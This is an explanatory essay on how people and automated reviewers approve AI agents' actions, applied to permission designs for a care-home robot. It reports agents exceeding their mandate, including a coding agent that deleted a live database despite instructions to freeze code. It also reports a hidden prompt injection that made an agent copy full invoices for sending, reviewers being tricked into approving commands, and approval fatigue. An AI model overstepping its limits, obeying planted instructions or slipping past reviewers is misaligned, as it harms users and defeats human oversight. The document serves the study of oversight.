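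Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scores risk and autonomy separately in real use. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by an AI model to do something such as run code or send a message. Anthropic's own model, Claude, scored each call from 1 to 10 for how much harm it could do if something went wrong, and from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be working. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Five of the groups were:

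| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who asked | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking whether computer systems were working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

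Claude gave stealing keys and checking systems the same autonomy score but very different risk scores, so the two scores measure different things, at least as Claude applied them. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

Retrieving medical records scored only 0.4 points below moving reactive chemicals, so data collection and physical action overlap here, as they did when members of the public rated police searches. This is weaker evidence than those surveys because no patient gave an opinion. Claude assigned the scores using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each one. The scores also measure risk rather than imposition, and Anthropic treats them as rough comparisons.

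About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that people can undo, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often agents would take irreversible actions in care homes or hospitals. A check for irreversible actions might also miss data collection, since retrieving a record leaves the database unchanged.

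Anthropic estimates that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. This is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People also supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

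### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Feng and colleagues worry that a person in the approver's role will stop paying attention and approve everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Neither percentage proves much alone. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, the high rejection rate suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them.

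A more direct test involved 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

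| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the ones it caught, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Some commands may look harmless to both the testers and auto mode. A care home that added a nurse's review after an automated one, expecting each to catch the other's mistakes, might therefore gain less than it hoped.

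Testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who see prompt after prompt stop reading them. But Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

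The experiment has other limits. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each saw only one dangerous command. A good reviewer lets safe commands through too, but one that blocked everything would still score 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default.

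Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Researchers outside the company have found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a fault that the available checks didn't reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden faults but felt confident anyway, after making only general checks or misreading the evidence.

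This matters for impositions that people can't easily see. A nurse will probably notice if a robot grips a resident's arm in the wrong place, but she is much less likely to notice that it kept a recording it should have deleted, or that it lied in a friendly reminder.

A better display of an agent's work doesn't always help people review it. In three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. This may be because it used green ticks to mark requirements as met, and some of the ticks were wrong.

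*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a prompt might ask to run a script with a routine name without showing its contents. Some reports involved both problems. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prompts prevented damage.

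### When software does the approving

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of one. Actions that the company considers safe, such as reading files, go ahead without review. For most others, a quick filter flags anything that looks suspicious, and the reviewer then reasons about it more carefully. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something.

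That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" proposed changes to a program without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

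OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

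OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did, but it also caught 90.3% of invented cases of agents going too far. Anthropic reports a similar figure, 89%, on different cases. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and tests with known dangers are much more informative. But testers at OpenAI found ways to trick the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox, and it might miss a harmless-looking request from an agent hiding its aims.

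OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on changes who decides about requests that already need approval, but it doesn't give the agent access to more folders or to the internet. Care homes could make the same distinction. If a manager replaced the nurse who approves a robot's requests with an automated reviewer, the robot would have more autonomy but no permission for any new kind of act.

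### Asking better questions, less often

People make better approval decisions when the prompt includes more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the approval prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction to share only the totals.

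Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
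| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence (that the file was built from full invoices, for example) may also have helped, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

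These volunteers caught far more dangers than Anthropic's testers did, even with the plainest prompt. That is unsurprising, because deciding on requests was their whole task, half of the requests were unsafe, and there were only 12. A nurse who sees one dangerous request a month is in a position more like the testers', or a worse one.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median time, 50 of the plainest would take about 14 minutes and 50 of the best about 28. A care home that wanted its nurses to read informative prompts would have to send them fewer.

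*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. The second can be less safe, because each unnecessary question uses up attention the person needs for the dangerous one. Suppose a robot takes 500 actions in a shift, and a dangerous one comes late. If it asks a nurse about all of them, and she does as well as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, she has a 5% chance of stopping it. Suppose instead that a filter sends her only five requests, and includes the dangerous one 80% of the time (an invented figure). If she does as well as the testers did early on, when they stopped 17%, her chance is 0.8 × 17%, or about 14%. The filter nearly triples her chance of stopping the dangerous action, even though it leaves that action out a fifth of the time, but she would still usually fail to stop it.

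Agents can also ask less often by having people approve a plan instead of every step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. The timing of checks matters too. In an experiment with 48 people for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), confirming an agent's work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with checking everything at the end, when a mistake might already have spoiled later steps. Of the participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks.

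Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people who hand over a task stop practising it. A nurse who only approves a robot's lifts might get worse at recognising a bad one. They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep doing some of the work themselves. They argue from earlier research and don't test these remedies on people who supervise agents. Still, their argument is a good reason not to judge an approval gate only by how well people use it in its first week.

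### When there is no time to ask

All of these experiments concern software that can wait for an answer, but a robot often can't. An object that drops 90 cm, roughly the height of an adult's hips, lands in √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 9.8) = 0.43 seconds. A falling person topples, which takes somewhat longer, but still far less than the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent on the plainest prompt. In 16.3 seconds, even a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would travel 6.5 metres.

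Catching a falling resident is one of the most physical things a care-home robot might do, and the robot has to decide on its own to do it. A rule that allowed less autonomy for acts that impose more on people would forbid the catch. If data collection were at the bottom of the scale, the same rule would let the robot decide on its own to send a month of recordings to the manufacturer, even though that decision could wait until a nurse had time to consider it.

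Software agents can face the same problem. Huang gives the example of an agent that responds to cyberattacks by cutting off computers and suspending accounts. He would let it act without approval, because an attacker can succeed before a person has read the approval request. An employee could then lose access to her work before anyone checks whether she did anything wrong.

People can still approve fast actions in advance. A resident and her nurse could agree that the robot may catch her if she falls, much as a user approves an agent's plan. They would have time to think and would have to answer only once. But they would be approving a type of action without seeing the situation in which it happens, so the robot would have to judge whether the resident was falling or bending down to pick up a slipper.

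An approval gate can also be dangerous in the middle of a movement. If a robot stopped halfway through lifting a resident to ask whether it should continue, she would hang there while the nurse read the prompt. The robot should ask before it lifts her. During the lift, she needs a way to tell the robot to stop without going through the nurse.

### Whose approval counts

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. If a nurse sends a robot to someone in a shared bedroom, the nurse can be its operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The woman in the next bed has none of these roles, although the robot may film her too.

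Better approval prompts don't solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues' design shows the user's instructions and helps the user enforce them. In the invoice example, it protects the suppliers' details only because the user asked for totals. If the user had asked for the full invoices to be sent, the same prompt would have helped the agent send them, whatever the suppliers wanted.

Automated reviewers also mostly check what the user wants. Claude Code's reviewer has some rules that protect other people, such as blocking changes to shared systems or to jobs the agent didn't start. But the examples on the scale Anthropic used to grade harm, which run from overwriting a temporary file to leaking a company's entire source code, concern damage to the company's code and data. None covers the harm an agent might do to a colleague by reading her private messages.

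A reviewer that checked for bystanders' consent would have a harder job than existing reviewers. Anthropic's reviewer sometimes misjudges what the user has agreed to, even though it can read the user's messages. A robot in a bedroom would have to interpret a resident who turned her face away, or a visitor who said nothing because she didn't know the robot was recording.

A nurse's approval is still useful because she may notice that the robot has chosen the wrong resident, or that a lift would hurt someone's injured shoulder. She also has a professional duty to the people in her care, which a coding agent's user doesn't have to strangers whose data are in a file. But if a resident has said she doesn't want the robot to touch her, the nurse's approval doesn't change the resident's answer.

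## How could authority be set for each kind of imposition?

A care-home manager could write the robot's permissions in at least two ways. Design A uses one cumulative scale with four levels: data collection, presence, nudging and physical action. Design B sets separate limits for data, presence, influence and contact. Both are untested illustrations. In each, the robot has to watch for falls, walk with unsteady residents and remind people to take their tablets.

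Design A takes a minute to set up. The robot must be able to steady people, so the manager chooses level 4, which also permits everything below it. She could lower the setting to level 1 at night, but then the robot couldn't catch a resident who fell on the way to the bathroom.

Design B takes longer:

| Kind | Unit | Default limit | When the robot may exceed it | Who may allow that | How it ends |
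|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Seconds kept, and who receives the data | Positions and posture, deleted after 1 second and sent to nobody | A stated purpose needs more, and no less intrusive method works as well | The resident | She withdraws consent, or six months pass without a review |
| Presence | Metres and minutes | 1.5 metres away for 10 minutes, never blocking a way out | She wants it closer or for longer | The resident | She sends it away, or the task is over |
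| Influence | Reminders per dose | One, with a true reason | She has agreed to a second reminder | The resident | She refuses, and the robot tells a nurse |
| Contact | Newtons and seconds | None | She asks for an arm, or is falling and has agreed to be caught | The resident, at the time or in advance | She is steady, or pulls away |

If a resident can't make one of these decisions, the people responsible for her care make a "best interests decision" under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. They have to consider her past and present wishes and, where practicable, consult those who care for her.

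Each kind of imposition also needs an autonomy level. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the robot could work at level 5 (deciding alone) when it keeps its distance, gives the one scheduled reminder or catches someone. A planned lift or a new recording can wait for approval, so it would be level 4, and both the resident and a nurse would have to approve it.

### Where the numbers come from

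The 1.5 metres is rounded up from the 1.47 metres that covered 80% of people in Gao and colleagues' experiment when the robot's arms were fully extended. The participants were 18 to 44 years old, and Gao and colleagues warn against treating the distances as fixed thresholds for everyone. They also measured each distance after the robot had stopped, so slow reactions made it smaller. At 0.4 metres per second, a resident who took a second longer to press the button would end up with the robot 40 cm closer, and would look more tolerant than she was. Of the 41 volunteers, 29 said that the sound of the robot's approach affected when they stopped it, so a night-time limit might need to cover noise as well as distance.

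For contact, a manager might start with 140 newtons, the limit in ISO's industrial standard for lasting contact with the hand or chest. But that standard excludes healthcare and public access. ISO has a separate standard for service robots, and says a new edition, still in the approval phase in mid-2026, considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 140 newtons is therefore only a placeholder until someone tests the robot with people like the residents.

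The six-month review comes from a real dispute about a bedroom camera. The other defaults are invented.

### Four cases

Suppose a resident trips in the corridor. Design A lets the robot catch her, but also lets it record the fall, keep the recording and lecture her about her slippers. Design B lets it only sense the fall, approach her and hold her up. Design B could still fail badly if the manager applied the 140-newton placeholder to catches. Holding up a resident can take several times that force, so the robot would let her fall to stay within its limit. Catches need their own limit, based on tests of what the robot can do without injuring anyone.

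Suppose staff at the home want to know whether a resident falls in her bedroom at night, and she hasn't agreed to be filmed. Under Design A, even level 1 lets the robot record her until morning. Design B allows a sensor that detects falls and keeps no images, while the robot waits in the corridor.

A dispute over a bedroom camera shows why a recording permission needs a purpose and an end date. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Redbridge (22 010 576)* (2023) describes a father who put a camera in his disabled son's care-home bedroom in 2013, after someone had damaged the son's belongings. By 2015 he was switching it on only occasionally. In 2021 he began checking the footage every week to see whether staff were following the night-time care plan, and he later installed a camera that let him watch live. A 2019 authorisation had required a best interests decision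 on the camera, with a review every six months, but the Ombudsman saw no evidence of the reviews.

The council had the camera removed in 2022. The Ombudsman criticised the council for not making a best interests decision first, but thought the outcome would have been the same. The father's worries had some basis, since a related investigation found faults in the night-time care. The home had agreed to send him electronic records of when staff entered the room, which are much less intrusive than video, but he complained that they didn't match the footage. On Design A's scale, the camera would have stayed at level 1 even as its purpose changed from protecting property to watching a man's care live.

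In the third case, a resident refuses her evening tablet. Design A's level 3 permits nudging without limiting how often, so the robot could ask her every five minutes until bedtime. Design B makes it stop and tell a nurse, which may be too strict for someone who refuses because she is distracted. In *Interventions maintaining eating Independence in nursing home residents*, staff describe respecting a refusal to eat, waiting a few minutes and offering again, which they find effective. Design B can allow a second offer if the resident has agreed to one, but a person should decide whether to go further.

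In the last case, the robot waits in a resident's doorway to walk with her when she gets up. Design A permits this as ordinary presence. A distance limit would permit it too, because the resident may be in bed three metres away. Only Design B's separate rule about ways out prevents it.

The robot's presence in the doorway can also become restraint. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer restrains someone by restricting her freedom of movement, whether or not she resists. If staff parked the robot there to keep in a resident who lacked capacity, they would need to reasonably believe that this was necessary to prevent harm to her, and it would have to be proportionate. These conditions cover acts intended to restrain, so they may not apply if someone parked the robot carelessly, even though it would block the resident just as much.

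### Counting the excess permissions

To compare the designs, each kind of imposition can be split into two powers:

- **Data:** sensing, and keeping a recording
- **Presence:** approaching or waiting nearby, and blocking a way out
- **Influence:** reminding once, and urging after a refusal
- **Contact:** steadying someone who wants help, and holding someone who doesn't

The table shows how many powers the robot has at that moment but doesn't need. Design A appears twice, once with the robot always at level 4 and once with it at the lowest level that would permit each job.

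| Case | Powers needed | Excess in Design A, always level 4 | Excess in Design A, lowest workable level | Excess in Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadying a falling resident | Sense, approach, steady | 5 | 5 (level 4) | 0 |
| Watching for falls at night | Sense | 7 | 1 (level 1) | 0 |
| Reminding someone, who then refuses | Sense, approach, remind once | 5 | 3 (level 3) | 0 |
| Waiting to walk with someone | Sense, wait nearby | 6 | 2 (level 2) | 0 |
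| Total | 9 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

Because falls come without warning, the robot would have to stay at level 4, which makes 23 the more realistic total for Design A. The zeros for Design B are less impressive than they look, because its limits follow the same list of powers. The count also treats keeping a recording and holding someone against her will as equally serious.

Of the 11 excess powers, only two, reminding and urging during a fall, exist because the scale is cumulative. The other nine exist because each level is too broad. For example, permission to sense a fall also covers recording it. Replacing the scale with four on/off switches would therefore remove only the first two, so most of Design B's advantage comes from its precise limits within each kind.

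### What changes the limits

Six other considerations affect every kind of imposition: consent, covertness, reversibility, duration, vulnerability and emergency.

Consent can make a forbidden act welcome, so it works better as a condition than as points on a scale. The Mental Capacity Act requires people to assume that a resident can make a decision unless someone establishes that she can't, and an unwise decision alone doesn't establish that. Nobody may therefore overrule her just because she refuses a useful tablet. Capacity also depends on the decision, so she might be able to refuse a tablet but not to weigh up six months of filming. When care homes ask residents to agree to recording, CQC (the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator) expects the homes to make clear that nobody will be worse off for refusing.

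People can't refuse an act that is hidden from them. CQC's *Using surveillance in your care service* says that hidden recording is likely to be appropriate only in rare circumstances, for a pressing reason and a short time. A robot needs at least as strong a reason to hide its attempts to influence someone, or to wait out of sight behind their door.

Acts that nobody can reliably undo, such as sending a video to the manufacturer, need more care before they happen. Design B could let the robot delete data by itself but require a person's approval before any data leave the building.

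How long an imposition lasts matters even when nothing else about it changes. According to the British Institute of Human Rights' *Surveillance a human rights issue*, recording someone in their bedroom all the time can be inhumane and degrading. Similarly, a robot that stands 1.5 metres away from someone all afternoon imposes much more than one that stands there for a minute.

A resident's vulnerability can tighten or loosen a limit. If she bruises easily, the robot should grip less firmly, but if she is hard of hearing, it may need to come closer to speak. Under the Act, her age, appearance or condition alone can't establish that she lacks capacity, so staff shouldn't use her frailty as a reason to ignore her refusal.

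An emergency can justify acting when there is no time to ask. For someone who lacks capacity, the Act ties restraint to how likely and how serious the harm is.

Design A would need all six of these too, so in practice it couldn't be as simple as one dial.

### How care, therapy and software grade permissions

Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity must first consider whether a less restrictive act would achieve the purpose "as effectively". Under this rule, often called the least restrictive option, people compare only acts that serve the same purpose, so they don't have to decide whether filming in general is milder than touching. They also don't have to prefer a milder act that doesn't work. *CCTV in care homes* says that providers are expected to ask, before installing cameras, whether a less intrusive measure would do the same job. A pressure mat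 beside the bed might replace a camera meant to detect when a resident gets up, but not one meant to show who has been hitting her.

Care workers and therapists use a more definite order called least-to-most prompting, in which they begin with the least help and add more only if the person doesn't respond. In *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, Hanniffy and Kelly (2025) trained three healthcare assistants at a dementia respite centre to use this method when helping people stand, drink and brush their teeth. The assistants gave a spoken prompt, then words with a gesture, then a demonstration, and finally physical help, waiting three seconds before each new step. All three improved, and at follow-up they carried out an average of 93% of steps correctly. That figure measures how well the staff followed the method, not whether residents became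 more independent.

The method is a good model for a robot that helps someone do what she wants, but it would be dangerous in a robot that treated silence as a failure to understand. With three seconds between prompts, that robot could go from saying "time to stand up" to putting a hand on the resident's arm in about nine seconds, even if she was silent because she didn't want to get up. A robot would have to tell refusing from not responding, which people sometimes find hard too.

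The mildest prompt isn't always the most useful. *A framework for rehabilitation for older adults living with dementia* notes that some people with Alzheimer's disease have difficulty imitating gestures, and that the help someone needs can vary with task, mood and time of day. Designers can also leave out the strongest prompts. The robot in *Promoting Social Engagement With a Multi-Role Dancing Robot for In-Home Autism Care* uses speech, then speech with gestures, then a break for jokes, and has no physical prompts.

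Software engineers often grade actions by their consequences. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sorts AI agents' actions into five tiers. Agents may observe, or make reversible changes to their own workspace, without asking. They must notify someone about reversible changes to shared work, and need a person's approval for outside effects such as sending an email. Irreversible or destructive actions need two people, or an emergency "break-glass" procedure with stricter identity checks, extra logging and a later review.

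The lecture's main example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. One credential gave it access to both the test and live systems. A care home could make a similar mistake by giving its robot a single login for the tablet schedule and the residents' recordings.

Observation is in the lowest tier here too, which suits an agent reading its own project's files but not one filming a bedroom. The rules for approvals transfer better. An approval covers one exact action, expires after 15 minutes in the lecture's example, and lapses if the circumstances change. If a nurse approved lifting a resident from a chair, the robot would have to check that the resident was still in the chair and still willing to be lifted.

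### What separate limits cost

Design A has five settings, including "off". If Design B had four grades and five autonomy levels for each kind of imposition, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. Staff would have to choose eight settings per resident, or 512 in a home with 64 residents. If 2% were wrong at any time (an invented rate), there would be about ten errors, compared with one or two under Design A. But a mistake under Design A could do more damage, because one wrong setting can permit several kinds of imposition at once.

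The categories can also miss some actions. In Yan's experiment, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories users could set rules for, so they ran automatically. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Under Design B, the robot should therefore refuse any act that its limits don't cover, though it would then stop to ask more often.

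People may also avoid making the choices that Design B offers. Most of Yan's participants chose "ask" for nearly everything. Of the 16 "never" rules they set, ten were for reading private information and six were for spending, sending and deleting combined. The sample was small and none of the categories involved touch, but these users were firmest about data, which Design A treats as the mildest kind of imposition.

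Design B is also harder to explain. A daughter can remember that the robot is "at level 4", though she may not realise what that includes, but she is unlikely to remember four limits and the exceptions to each.

### A few named profiles

The manager could keep Design B's limits but combine them into a few named profiles, much as Codex does with its built-in settings. Staff would choose a name, and the robot would enforce the limits behind it:

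| Profile | Data | Presence | Influence | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rooms | Positions, deleted after 1 second | 1.5 metres away | None | Catching a fall |
| Night watch | Fall sensor, no images kept | Corridor only, unless someone falls | None | Catching a fall |
| Tablet round | Whether she took the tablet | 1.5 metres away | One reminder | Catching a fall |
| Walking help | Posture, deleted after 1 second | Within arm's reach | None | Steadying arm, catching a fall |

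The profiles don't form a ranking. Tablet round lets the robot remind a resident but not offer her an arm, while Walking help does the reverse. In every profile, the robot would keep exits clear, stop when someone refused, and catch only people who had agreed to it or had a best interests decision in place.

Residents should be able to tighten any limit for themselves and change their minds later. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they examined let users change permissions over time, but that academic proposals largely left this out. If two people share a bedroom, the robot should follow the stricter of their data limits whenever both are in view, so that one resident's consent to filming doesn't cover the other.

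Profiles bring back some of Design A's bluntness. A resident who wants two reminders doesn't fit Tablet round, and if the manager created a new profile for every such preference, staff would soon have 64 to choose from. Letting residents adjust a few limits within a profile would be better. Staff will also sometimes forget to switch profiles, so Walking help could expire after half an hour and return the robot to Shared rooms. If the resident were still leaning on the robot's arm, the switch would have to wait until she was safely seated.
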